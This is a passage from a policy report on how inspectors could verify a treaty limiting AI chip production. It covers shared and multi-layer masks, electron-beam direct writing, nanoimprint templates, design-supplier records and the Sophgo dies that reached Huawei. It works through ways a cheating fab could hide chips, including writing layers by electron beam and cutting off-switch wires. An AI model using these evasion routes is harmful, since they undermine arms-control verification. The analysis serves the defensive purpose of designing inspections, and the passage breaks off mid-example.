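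The fab may also not know about every customer. Muse Semiconductor, an American broker for TSMC, combines projects as small as one square millimetre into a block that meets TSMC's minimum size. It finds the participants, reserves the area and submits the combined design. Tiny Tapeout puts many people's small circuits inside a single chip, and one of its 2025 chips contained most of the projects from three earlier rounds. The registry would need the broker's list of participants, though an entry for each hobbyist's circuit would be pointless.

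Brokers check the designs mainly for mistakes. According to Tech Design Forums' *Share and share alike*, the assembler of a shuttle measures each project's size and connection pads and compares them with what the customer declared. This would catch a design too large for its slot, but would not show whether the design was for a radio or an AI accelerator.

Customers who share a wafer normally see very little of each other's work. Muse sends each one 100 sample chips from a 300 mm wafer. A customer can ask for a whole wafer, but the other projects are removed from it first. The service that Wong and Omid-Zohoor describe lets participants have intact wafers, which they need for further processing. It protects the designs by accepting only approved US organisations and requiring a confidentiality agreement between the user, the service, the wafer broker and TSMC.

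Treaty inspectors would need to take similar care, because opening a random tile on a shared mask could expose a design whose owner has nothing to do with the dispute. The mask team could build a separate tree of tile commitments for each customer's area and join the trees at the top, so that opening one customer's tiles would reveal nothing about the others. Contracts would also need to change, since the US service forbids users from sending wafers or chips out of the country. Inspectors would have to test any samples in the US.

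### Exposing part of a mask

A scanner can print only part of a mask, using movable metal blades to block light from the rest. According to UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Job Set Up Guide*, users of one machine enter the mask's code, then the size and position of the area they want, and the machine sets its blades to match.

*Stepper Reticle Layout vs Wafer Layout* (John, 2024) shows that the scanner can also print different areas of a mask at different places on the same wafer. So a record that the fab loaded a mask for a certain lot doesn't show which areas of the mask it printed. Suppose a mask holds a phone chip and an AI chip side by side. If the fab makes 5,000 exposures of the full mask and another 2,000 of the AI half alone, it has printed 5,000 phone chips and 7,000 AI chips. A count of exposures that didn't record the area printed would suggest 7,000 of each.

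Ordinary shuttle masks offer some protection against a fab printing one design alone. The UCSB guide calls for 0.75 mm of opaque border between areas, measured on the wafer, because light leaks around the blades. Europractice's instructions for TSMC shuttles specify a cutting lane of only 0.08 mm around each design. That is too narrow for blades to isolate one design cleanly, at least on a machine like UCSB's. If one project on a supposed shuttle mask has a wide opaque border, inspectors should ask why the fab might want to print it alone.

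Other masks, called multi-layer masks, need wide borders because they carry several layers of the same chip, which the fab prints one at a time. *Cost-driven mask strategies considering parametric yield, defectivity, and production volume* (Jeong, Kahng and Progler, 2011) contrasts them with the usual masks for high-volume products, which hold many copies of one layer. Europractice's version has one layer in each quadrant, which cuts the number of masks by a factor of four and their cost by about 60 percent. *True reticle cost saving by multi level reticle approach* (Struck and Kirbach, 2008) reports that the German chipmaker Infineon offered multi-layer masks as a standard option for its advanced logic chips.

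Mask costs explain the appeal. In a conference talk, Nothelfer (2010) said a mask for a mass-produced processor typically printed more than 50,000 wafers, but a foundry's mask might print only 1,000. At that volume, masks could easily become the largest part of the lithography cost.

Multi-layer masks would make a secret set harder to find. Sixty layers would fit on 15 plates, and 200 random checks among 5,000 masks would have a 46 percent chance of finding at least one of those plates, compared with 91 percent for 60 separate masks. But each chip would have to fit in a quarter of the exposure field, which is at most 13 by 16.5 mm, or about 215 mm² before subtracting the borders. That is far too small for a processor like the H100, so the method would suit chiplets better than large single-die processors. The fab would also need about four times as many exposures to cover each wafer, which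 would slow production.

These masks also complicate wafer counts. If a scanner's log shows that wafers passed under a four-layer mask 1,000 times, the fab may have processed only 250 wafers, four times each. The log has to include the blade position so that inspectors can count each layer separately.

### How many chips a shared mask can print

If each of the 65 or so fields on a wafer contains one copy of every design, a batch of 25 wafers yields

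25 × 65 = 1,625 copies of each design.

To get 100,000 copies, the fab would have to print about 1,540 wafers, more than 60 times as many. No honest customer would do this with a small chip, because about 50 copies of a 4 by 4 mm design would fit in a field of its own, and a dedicated mask set could therefore print 100,000 of them on about 31 wafers.

Real prototype orders are even smaller than 1,625 chips. Europractice bases its shipping dates on orders of fewer than 200 chips. Muse accepts repeat orders for up to six months after the first delivery, with a minimum of 300 chips, or five wafers at 65 fields each. A run of hundreds of wafers from a shuttle mask would therefore be very suspicious.

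Such a run may already break the supplier's rules. The German foundry group X-FAB, in *Flexible prototyping solutions to make your ideas come alive in silicon*, rules out volume production with shuttle masks. But this is a condition of sale, and the masks could physically print far more wafers. Europractice allows low-volume production with multi-layer masks under certain conditions, so an order labelled "prototype" is weak evidence of how the fab will use the masks later.

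An ordinary shuttle run produces little computing power. Wong and Omid-Zohoor say blocks typically range from about 1 by 1 mm to 4 by 4 mm, with 20 to 25 projects on each mask. Printing even the largest of these blocks 1,625 times would use only about as much silicon area as 30 full-field processors. A treaty that limits the number of AI chips could allow this, but one that bans them might not, because a few hundred prototypes are enough to test a new design before moving it to a secret fab.

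Inspectors should enforce a limit by counting exposures instead of wafers. Suppose an AI chiplet fills a quarter of a mask and has borders wide enough for the scanner's blades to block the rest of the mask. The fab could print only that quarter, place the copies close together, and fit about 260 on a wafer, so it could make 100,000 chiplets with 385 wafers. It would still need about 100,000 exposures.

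### Entries for each area and layer

A registry that listed only mask sets could not record any of these arrangements properly. It would need an entry for each plate, linked to the design versions that use it, with rules along these lines:

1. The plate's entry divides the whole pattern into rectangles. Each rectangle has one owner and prints one layer of one design, and test patterns and alignment marks have rectangles of their own. No part of the plate is left unexplained.
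2. Each design version lists the rectangle that prints each of its layers. Several versions can use the same rectangle, and back-up copies count as alternatives to it. Each chip position on a wafer may receive layers from only one version.
3. The scanner's log records the blade position for every exposure, and the registry adds one to the total of each rectangle that the light reached.
4. For each layer, the registry adds up the exposures across all versions and compares the total with the layers before and after it. The fab has to account for any difference with scrap or stored wafers that inspectors can examine.
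5. A rectangle registered for prototypes has a fixed limit, perhaps 3,250 exposures, which is enough for two batches of 25 wafers. To print more, the company has to register the design for production and pass the usual screening.

Very small designs could have simpler entries, because a one-square-millimetre circuit can't hold much computing power. But the registry should add together the areas of neighbouring rectangles with the same ultimate owner. Otherwise a company could divide one large AI chip into 25 supposed projects, each small enough to avoid a closer look. Inspectors who checked the layout would see this, because separate chips have cutting lanes between them and no wires connecting them.

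## Chips made without masks

A registry of masks and the areas on them can only record layers that a fab prints from masks. An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the wafer, and according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System*, writing can start as soon as a technician loads the layout file. Inspectors would then have no masks to count or compare and no mask shop records to check. How much this matters depends mostly on how fast the machines can write.

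### What limits the writing speed

An electron-beam writer moves a focused beam across the resist and switches it on and off to form the pattern. The resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose, so the shortest possible writing time is:

time = dose × area written / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. At a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a beam current of one microampere, exposing all of it takes 30 × 707 / 1 = 21,210 seconds, or about 5.9 hours. If the pattern covers half the wafer, writing takes about 2.9 hours. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a current EUV scanner that prints at least 220 wafers an hour, or roughly 650 in those 2.9 hours.

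An advanced chip has many layers this fine. *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* (van Gerven) puts the number of EUV layers at up to 14 for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and more than 20 for its 3-nanometre process. *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (TrendForce, 2024) cites a report of 20 for Samsung's 3-nanometre process and in the high 20s for its next one. At 2.9 hours per layer, the beam would take 41 hours per wafer to write 14 layers and 82 hours to write 28. If it also wrote all the coarser layers of a 5-nanometre chip, each wafer would take about ten days.

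A stronger beam would write faster, but its electrons repel one another, which spreads the beam and blurs the pattern. One microampere is already a high current for a single beam drawing the finest lines.

A more sensitive resist would need a lower dose, but the pattern would be less reliable. Electrons arrive at random, and at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre a dot 28 nanometres across receives only about 1,150 of them. The exposure then varies by about 3 percent from dot to dot, and on a chip with billions of small features, some will receive a dose too far from the intended one and fail. Reducing the variation to 1 percent takes 10,000 electrons per dot, or a dose of about 260 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Writing half the wafer would then take about 26 hours instead of 2.9.

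The machine also has to receive the pattern fast enough. On a grid of 5-nanometre squares, a wafer has about 2.8 million billion squares, and a single beam that switched a billion times a second would take 33 days to cover them. Single-beam machines save time by skipping empty areas, and some expose a whole rectangle at once. A machine with many beams divides the squares among them, but to write one wafer an hour it would still have to supply them with almost 800 gigabits of pattern data a second.

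Moving the wafer takes time too. The single-beam machine described in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* writes at most one square millimetre before the wafer has to move. The machine only takes wafers up to 200 mm, but a 300 mm wafer has about 70,700 such squares. If each move took a tenth of a second, moving would add about two hours per layer.

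### Machines with many beams

The Dutch company Mapper made the most serious attempt to overcome these limits. Its FLX-1200, installed at the French research institute CEA-Leti, had 65,000 beams and a target of one wafer an hour for 28-nanometre chips. Published results ranged from half a wafer an hour to nearly the target. In one standard test, the machine took just under an hour to write 100 squares of 5 by 5 mm, which together cover 3.5 percent of a wafer.

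Mapper hoped each machine would process 10 wafers an hour and a cluster of them would process 100, but it went bankrupt in 2018. Van Gerven's *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper* reports that ASML had decided around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough for mass production. After EUV began to succeed, Mapper started promoting its machines for making chips that each have a unique pattern, a use that interested the US military. ASML's chief executive thought this market would need at most one machine a year.

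ASML nevertheless bought Mapper's intellectual property. According to van Gerven, the Pentagon had urged the Dutch government to keep the technology away from hostile states after Mapper approached potential investors from China. ASML (2019) also said it planned to hire most of Mapper's employees. The best-developed design for fast direct writing therefore belongs to a company with little reason to sell it, though some of the knowledge may have spread. A factory near Moscow made components for Mapper's machines and was still operating in early 2019.

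The American company Multibeam is the most visible developer today. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* (LaPedus) describes its new MBX machine, which has about 18 small columns with one beam each. The machine writes features of 30 nanometres or less, compared with 80 for the previous model, and Multibeam says it is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine. A conference abstract published by SEMI had earlier claimed a hundredfold gain for Multibeam's technology. Neither figure is much use without a baseline. Multibeam's product page, *MBX-300*, advertises "production-relevant throughput" but doesn't give wafers per hour. A tenfold improvement on the 2.9-hour example would mean only about three wafers an hour.

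LaPedus lists advanced packaging, optical chips, quantum computing and secure chip identification among Multibeam's markets. The company isn't aiming at leading-edge processors. The foundry SkyWater has received one of its systems, and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered an MBX for delivery in 2027. Converge Digest reports that Multibeam raised $31 million in a funding round from investors including the venture arms of the foundry UMC and the chip designer MediaTek. That is about a sixth of the $180 million price LaPedus gives for one EUV scanner. A state that saw direct writing as a way around a treaty could easily spend more than Multibeam raised.

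| Machine | Beams | Finest pattern | Overlay error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE:3800E scanner | Uses masks | 13 nm | 0.9 nm or less | 220 wafers an hour or more |
| Mapper FLX-1200 | 65,000 | For 28 nm chips | About 15 nm | Up to about 1 wafer an hour |
| Multibeam MBX | About 18 | 30 nm or less | Not stated | 10 times a single beam |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University's writer | 1 | 8 nm | About 12 nm | Not stated |

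Overlay error is the distance by which a new layer misses its intended position on the layers below. The single-beam machine draws finer lines than an EUV scanner can. But where wires repeat every 30 nanometres, an overlay error of 12 nanometres could easily connect a wire to the wrong neighbour. A secret run written by beam would therefore probably have a low yield, as well as being slow.

Export controls won't keep single-beam machines away from a determined state. The Hangzhou government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) describes Xizhi, a commercial machine that draws 8-nanometre lines and was developed at a Zhejiang University institute. Its developers say leading Chinese laboratories had long been unable to buy such equipment abroad. They intend Xizhi for quantum chips and early development work, where designs change often and a few samples are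 enough.

### Masks for most layers and a beam for a few

A cheater would get more from an electron beam by using it only where the desired design differs from what the registered masks print. The chip company eASIC has used this approach legitimately, customising otherwise standard chips by writing a single layer of vias with an electron beam.

Sparse layers suit a beam best because writing time depends on the area exposed. One example is a cut layer, which removes pieces of printed lines. SemiAnalysis describes an Intel metal layer that took three ordinary EUV exposures, two of them with cut masks. If the cuts cover 5 percent of the wafer, the beam needs about 18 minutes per wafer at the low dose and 2.6 hours at the high one, not counting time for data handling and movement.

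The earlier example of a secret chip version involved eight unregistered masks and 3,000 wafers. If the fab wrote those eight layers with a beam, it would not need the masks, so inspectors who froze the mask stores and checked every plate would find nothing wrong. One machine could write the layers in about a year at the low dose if all eight were as sparse as the cuts. At half coverage, finishing in the same time would take ten machines.

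The exposure counts of the shared masks would still reveal the extra wafers, just as they would if the fab had used secret masks. The registry should therefore require a record for every patterned layer on every wafer, showing which registered mask, registered template or logged writing job produced it. A layer with no record would need an explanation.

Counting would not catch a fab that used all the registered masks normally and then added one small exposure of its own. Suppose an off-switch sends its signal through one wire. After the registered mask has printed that layer, the fab could use an electron beam to open a gap in the resist above the wire on each of the wafer's 65 chips, and the next etching step would cut the wire. Writing would take a tiny fraction of a second per chip, so finding the right spots would take most of the time. Many resists respond to both light and electrons,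 so the fab might not need an extra coating.

An overlay error of 12 to 15 nanometres would hardly matter for the wide wires near the top of a chip, but in the finest layers the cut might damage the neighbouring wire and ruin the chip. A treaty could require designers to route the off-switch's connections through those layers and to use several separate paths. This would make the attack harder, but inspectors would still need to examine some finished chips.

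Inspectors would also need to choose those chips carefully. Unlike an altered mask, a beam can treat each chip differently, so a fab could alter only the chips at certain positions on each wafer. If inspectors always took their samples from the same position, the fab could leave the chips there unaltered.

Making every chip different could also help the inspectorate. A beam under its control could write a different serial number on each chip before the wafer was cut, whereas Bloom and colleagues would print a shared number from a mask. If a chip disappeared between the wafer and the packaging company, its number would be missing from the list. Writing the numbers would add a step to production, but they could be coarse and cover very little area.

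A beam is less useful for hiding a completely new AI chip. The fab would also have to write or secretly print the coarser layers, and printing those alone would take dozens of masks. Laser machines can write patterns of about 200 nanometres and above without masks, which might cover some upper wiring layers, but the fab would then have more slow machines to hide.

### Nanoimprint templates

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp, called a template, into liquid resist, and a flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist before the template lifts off. The template does the same job as a mask. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* describes the leading machine, which takes 6-inch templates, prints a field of 26 by 33 mm and draws lines as narrow as 14 nanometres. Canon (2024) announced the delivery of one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a chip industry consortium.

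Speed is much less of an obstacle for nanoimprint lithography. Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, put the output at 25 wafers an hour for each cell of the machine, or 100 for the usual set of four. They estimate that such a set costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner. But they think overlay errors are about four times too large for critical layers, and report that chipmakers testing the machine complain about defects. Most of these problems would matter less to a state than to a company, because a state might accept a poor yield.

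An imprint template can be registered like a mask, but the mask writer's log would show only one job, however many templates came from it. A multi-beam mask writer makes a master, a special imprint machine copies it onto several submasters, and the submasters are used to make the working templates that touch the wafers. The registry would therefore have to record each template's parent, and the treaty would have to cover the copying machines. Inspectors could also count the blanks, but templates use the same blanks as DUV masks, and the supply of those is harder to track than the supply of EUV blanks.

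The number of templates needed depends on how long each one lasts. Koch and Patel say a template lasts about 50 wafers, while Canon claims more than ten times as many. In one development test, a template with a simple pattern of holes lasted up to 125 lots, or 3,125 wafers at 25 per lot. Printing 14 layers on 10,000 wafers would take 2,800 templates at the low figure and 56 at the high one. Customers' experience is probably the better guide for complex patterns, and a fab that used up thousands of templates a year could hide a spare set among them quite easily. Every worn template would have to be destroyed in front of witnesses, as a mask would.

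Template patterns are also the same size as the patterns on the chip, while mask patterns are four times larger. A template tile of one square millimetre would contain about 150 million transistors, 16 times as many as a mask tile of the same size, so inspectors should open smaller tiles. They could check the master template thoroughly and then only confirm that each working template was a copy of it.

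Templates for advanced chips may soon become more common. DNP (Dai Nippon Printing) has developed one with 10-nanometre lines and aims to start mass production in 2027. Van Gerven (2025), in *DNP unveils 10 nm nanoimprint template for next-gen chip production*, notes that others have been sceptical of Canon's claim to rival EUV. A treaty should require templates to be registered from the start, while few machines use them. Koch and Patel warn that Japan's export rules don't prevent a buyer from re-exporting Canon's machine to a Chinese fab, so inspectors should track each machine after its first sale.

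### How many chips a beam could hide

The table estimates how many direct-write machines a state would need to make AI processors in one year. It assumes one microampere per machine, 80 percent uptime and 39 good chips per wafer. The middle columns cover a chip with 14 fine layers, each exposed over half its area, and ignore the coarser layers. The last column covers the mixed case, with one sparse layer written at the high dose.

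| Processors | Wafers | Machines for 14 layers, low dose | Machines for 14 layers, high dose | Machines for one sparse layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | Under 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 257 | 1.5 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 2,565 | 15 | 131 | 0.9 |

Making a whole chip would probably take more machines than estimated, because the estimate leaves out data limits, wafer movements and the poor yield from overlay errors. Under a limit on chip numbers, direct writing of whole chips starts to matter at around 10,000 processors a year, the bottom of Baker's range for a serious violation. Reaching 100,000 would take a hall full of machines that hardly anyone else uses in production. A ban is more vulnerable, because one machine might produce a few hundred prototypes in a year. A rule requiring security features is the most vulnerable, because a single machine could alter 100,000 processors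 otherwise made from registered masks.

Declaring the machines would be an easy precaution, and a treaty could borrow a definition from US export law. The control list in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers electron-beam machines that write directly on wafers if the beam is 15 nanometres or narrower, or if the overlay error is below 27 nanometres. Mapper's beam was about 25 nanometres wide, so the list would have covered its machine only because of its overlay error. The list also covers imprint machines that can produce features of 45 nanometres or less.

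That definition leaves out speed, which matters most to a treaty on chip numbers. It would put a slow university machine in the same class as one that writes ten wafers an hour. The treaty could require a simple declaration for every machine on the list and stricter monitoring above a set beam current, perhaps one microampere in total. A laboratory can turn an ordinary electron microscope into a slow writer for under $100,000, but there are too many of these microscopes, so the rules would have to exclude them. Inspectors should still check that a fab's electron-beam inspection machines have no equipment for writing patterns.

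The easiest rule for a declared fab would be to ban direct-write machines from its advanced production lines unless the fab showed a need for one. An approved machine would have a sealed recorder on its data cable, like the one suggested for mask writers. The recorder would compare each file with its registered commitment and log the wafers written. The fab should also keep a sample wafer from each job, because a direct-write run leaves no mask to examine.

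Baker's measures against undeclared chipmaking machines include cameras and perimeter monitoring at suppliers where production is especially centralised. These measures suit ASML's scanners better than electron-beam writers, which a university institute can develop. Scher and Thiergart suggest shared export controls on AI chips and their main components, but doubt that such agreements would hold if a country later decided to break them. Judging by Xizhi, export controls on writing machines may have the same problem, so inspectors would need declarations from domestic makers and research laboratories as well as from exporters.

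The estimates would change quickly if someone built the machine Mapper had planned. At 10 wafers an hour, one could write 14 layers for 100,000 processors in about six months, if it matched the resolution and overlay of an EUV scanner. Makers of these machines should therefore have to report the measured speed of each new model, so that the inspectorate could tighten the rules before fabs installed it.

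## Checking declarations against the records of design suppliers

A chip written by electron beam needs no masks, but its designers still need software, data about the fab's process and usually some ready-made circuit blocks. Other companies often supply these and know who bought what and when. Their records can show that somebody was designing a chip for a particular process, though not what is on a mask. That evidence matters most when the registry lists no such chip.

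| Record | Usual holder | Chip size | Process | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Design-software company | Rough guess from the number of licences | Sometimes | Start and end of the licence |
| Software usage log | The designer | Rough guess from hours of use | Sometimes | Each session |
| Downloads of process data | The fab | No | Yes | Each download |
| Licence for a circuit block | Block vendor | Partly, from the type of block | Yes, if the block is a finished layout | Delivery |
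| Royalty report | Block vendor | No, but gives the number of chips sold | Rarely | Each reporting period |
| Design-service contract | Design-service firm | Yes | Yes | Planned and actual tape-out |

These records last for different lengths of time. US export rules generally require companies to keep export records for five years. A vendor has reason to keep a royalty agreement for as long as the chip is on sale. Usage logs are the least likely to survive, because the designer can delete them. A state could store a mask set for years before using it, so a treaty should set a minimum retention period for all of these records, perhaps ten years.

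### Software licences and usage logs

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, all based in the United States, sell most of it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts their combined share of the world market at 70 to 78 percent. The design process has more than 40 steps, and few other companies sell software for all of them. At least one of these three companies, and often more than one, will therefore normally have some record of an advanced chip.

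The supplier knows which programs a customer has licensed, how many people can use them at once and when the licence ends. This gives inspectors a rough idea of what the customer could be designing. A company that rents five copies of a layout program for three months is very unlikely to have designed an 80-billion-transistor processor on its own. Some licences also indicate which manufacturing process a design is for. In August 2022, the US restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest processes, and suppliers then made versions without support for them for customers in China.

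Usage logs are more informative. Each time an engineer opens a program, a licence server grants permission and records the user, the computer and the time. If engineers used the final layout checks heavily and then stopped, that would suggest a tape-out. But the designer typically runs the server and could edit the log, so inspectors would need the supplier to receive a copy as the designer worked.

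Suppliers already collect some of the information a treaty would need. According to SEMI's *ESD Alliance 2026 Export Webinar* (2026), US rules require an export licence if a supplier knows that its software will help design an advanced chip for production in China or certain other countries. This gives the supplier a legal reason to ask which process and fab the customer will use. The same controls cover licence keys, the codes that unlock the software. However, letting a customer use a program on the supplier's own computers isn't automatically an export. A treaty should still cover this cloud use, because the supplier holds the usage log and the designer can't delete it.

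Pirated design software does not appear in suppliers' licence records. Reinsch and Junusova cite an undated estimate by an industry committee that 30 to 40 percent of all EDA use relies on pirated licences. Pirates forge the keys, copy the identity of a licensed computer onto others, or alter the program so that it skips the licence check. Piracy is harder for advanced chips because the software has to keep up with the fab's changing process data, but a state has far more resources than an ordinary pirate.

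A state may be able to design undeclared chips with licensed software instead of pirated copies. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, acquired many EDA licences that last ten years and support designs down to 7 nanometres. It can keep using the software without updates or technical support, and inspectors can't learn about any particular chip designed since from the record of the sale. A licence with no end date would allow this indefinitely.

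The name on a licence may also be false. Reinsch and Junusova describe how a subsidiary of the Chinese defence group CETC bought American design software through distributors in Hong Kong, and how the weapons maker Norinco bought some through intermediaries in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands. Inspectors would need to know who used the software as well as who paid for it.

### The fab's process data

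A process design kit (PDK) contains the standard components and rules that engineers need to design for one process at one fab. The fab gives it to customers under a confidentiality agreement, which leaves a record of the exact process and when the customer began work. That record doesn't show the size of the chip or whether the customer finished it.

A company's pattern of downloads is better evidence than its first download. Fabs update their kits about once a month on average and build licence checks into them. Reinsch and Junusova say an outdated or pirated kit causes errors when the designer verifies the chip, which quickly makes the fab suspicious. A company that tapes out a large chip after downloading only the first version of a kit probably had help from somebody who had the later versions.

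All this assumes that the fab is honest. A cheating fab can give its current process design kit to a secret design team and leave no record. The companies that make chip design software offer a partial check, because they work with fabs to fit each new kit into their software. They would know about a new process, but not about every designer who received the kit.

The fab also records each tape-out. TSMC says in its annual report that customers taped out products on a version of its 4-nanometre process in 2025, so it must know which customers did. Its tape-out records should match the registry entry for entry. But because the fab controls these records, inspectors would want to compare them with records from the customers and from the companies that sold those customers circuit blocks.

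### Licences and royalties for circuit blocks

Ready-made blocks, some bought and some reused from the chip designer's earlier work, make up more than half of many complex chips and sometimes as much as 80 percent. The British company Arm had about 40 percent of the market for licensed blocks in 2020, and Synopsys had 20 percent.

Licences for interfaces would be the most useful to an inspectorate. A designer who licenses a block for connecting a processor to HBM on a 5-nanometre process is almost certainly planning a powerful chip, and possibly an AI accelerator. If the registry contains no such chip two years later, inspectors should ask what happened to the project. There may be an innocent explanation, since companies cancel many projects before tape-out.

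A block delivered as a finished layout reveals more than one delivered as source code, because it fits only one process. If the fab merges the layout into the customer's design, the merge also links the block to a specific tape-out and date. Source code could be used in several chips on several processes, and the vendor might learn about them only through royalties.

Royalty reports arrive after the chips go on sale and give an independent figure for output. Suppose a fab's exposure records imply 39,000 good chips from 1,000 wafers, but the designer pays royalties on 25,000. The other 14,000 could be unsold in a warehouse, or the designer could be hiding them. Customers save money by under-reporting, so vendors often have a contractual right to audit the reports. But a state that hid chips from inspectors would also hide them from the vendor, so matching figures would prove little. Vendors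 also sell some design blocks for a single fee, with no later reports.

A cheater can avoid these records by designing its own blocks. HiSilicon has been working to replace Arm's technology with designs based on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone can use without a licence. An HBM interface is difficult to design, but a state with a large chip company could afford to try. The lack of a licence is therefore weak evidence that a chip has no such interface.

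### Contracts with design-service firms

Some companies hire a design-service firm to turn their circuit into a layout and take it to tape-out. The contract normally specifies the process, the fab, the schedule and the expected chip size. The firm also has correspondence with the customer and often the layout file, so it holds more evidence than any other supplier.

A design-service firm may also order the wafers in its own name. The fab may then not know which company will receive the chips, so the registry would have to name both the firm and that company. Inspectors could ask design-service firms for a list of all their tape-outs and look for any missing from the registry.

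A supplier's word would be weak evidence if the cheating government had influence over the supplier. VeriSilicon, a Chinese company that licenses blocks and designs custom chips, counts China's state-backed chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, among its major shareholders. Inspectors from a rival state would discount what VeriSilicon told them, even though the fund's stake doesn't show that the company would lie. China would have similar doubts about American suppliers, because the US government has already restricted whom they may serve.

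### The US restrictions of 2025 and China's own suppliers

The US used that power in May 2025. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes letters from BIS to three EDA companies. BIS told Cadence that it now needed a licence to export two categories of design software and technology if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Evertiq's *U.S. imposes new export restrictions on chip design software to China* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that the government had also revoked the existing licences of some vendors of various products.

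The restrictions lasted just over a month. After American and Chinese officials held trade talks in London in June, the US dropped the new requirements and China sped up its approvals of rare-earth exports. According to ALLPCB's *US Lifts EDA Export Curbs, Giants Resume China Sales* (2025), the US withdrew the restrictions on Synopsys in a letter dated 2 July. Synopsys and Cadence quickly said they were restoring access in China, according to Kharon. Older controls on software for the most advanced chips remained.

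The episode shows that denying a rival these tools conflicts with monitoring how it uses them. While the suppliers could not serve Chinese customers, they gained no new records of what those customers were designing. A lasting ban would push every Chinese designer towards old licences, pirated copies or domestic software, none of which an American supplier can see. A treaty that relied on suppliers' records would have to guarantee continued sales to declared designers, perhaps in exchange for their usage logs.

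Chinese companies already supply a growing share of the software used in China:

| Year | Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.24% |
| 2020 | 11.5% |
| 2022 | 12.5% |

Reinsch and Junusova, who report these figures, argue that export controls are speeding up the change. The EDA industry's trade group, which wants access to the Chinese market, helped fund their report. Controls seem to be only part of the explanation, since the share in their figures rose fastest before the US restricted software for the newest transistors in 2022. But US sanctions on Huawei began in 2019 and probably encouraged some companies to switch.

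American suppliers' records would cover most advanced Chinese designs today. The three leading companies had about 80 percent of the Chinese market in 2023, down from 90 percent in 2021. The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean, had 6 percent in 2024. It says its tools support designs down to 7 nanometres, but they cover only part of the design process. According to TrendForce, Huawei's chip designers have also worked with local companies on tools for 14-nanometre chips. Experts cited in the CSIS report doubt that China will have leading tools of its own within the next decade.

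A treaty could easily last longer than that. Chinese suppliers would then hold more of the evidence, and some would be controlled by the state under inspection. After the US put Empyrean on its restricted trade list in December 2024, the company transferred control to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group. Inspectors could still use such a company's records to check whether a designer's declarations were consistent, but not as independent proof.

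### How Sophgo's chips reached Huawei

A chip's layout can be registered under the wrong company's name even if the layout is accurate and the chip was printed from the right masks. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off. On 9 October 2024 TechInsights reported finding an Ascend 910B, Huawei's leading AI processor at the time, on a Huawei training card, according to Asia Times. When TechInsights took the processor apart, it found a die that TSMC had made.

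The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list when it placed the order. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October that a restricted company might have received a customer's chip. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and said in a statement on 27 October that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this (Taipei Times, 2024).

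The US government responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nanometres or finer to China if customers could use them for AI. On 15 January 2025 it added Sophgo to the same restricted list as Huawei (South China Morning Post, *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, 2025) and issued the foundry due-diligence rule.

In an April Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025), Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had more than two million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Neither figure is a published count from TSMC. Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because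 the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales.

A year later, in October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC-made dies in several samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C.

At 39 good chips per wafer, the figure used earlier for a full-size processor, two to three million dies would take about 51,000 to 77,000 wafers. A single set of DUV masks could have made them all, since such masks can print hundreds of thousands of wafers. Under a treaty, the registry entry for that set could have been accurate in everything except the customer. The layout would have matched the masks, the masks would have matched the chips, and the exposure count would have been right.

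If a treaty limited each country's AI chips, these dies would have counted against China whether Sophgo or Huawei received them, because both companies are Chinese. The false name would matter more if the front company's chips counted against a third country's quota, or if the treaty barred particular companies or military users from receiving chips.

A registry would at least have identified the kind of chip. Heim told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should therefore not have made it for any company based in China. Screening software would have counted the same multipliers whatever the customer's name. TSMC's defence concerns what happened after delivery. The company says in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" of who ends up using its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

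Design records might have exposed the false customer sooner if Huawei's engineers drew the layout, because Sophgo would have taped out a very large chip while making little use of design software itself. If Sophgo's engineers designed the chip and Huawei bought it, the records would look normal, and inspectors would have to follow the finished dies. The teardown worked in either case, but only after TSMC had delivered the dies. The inspectorate should therefore regularly buy AI products, take them apart, and check that the company selling each one appears in the registry entry for its dies.

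### Checking one suspicious filing

Suppose a small company registers a network switch made on a declared fab's 5-nanometre process. It gives an area of 600 mm², lists no links to HBM and names itself as the designer. The screening software agrees that the layout describes a switch. Inspectors then ask the suppliers for their records of the company over the previous year:

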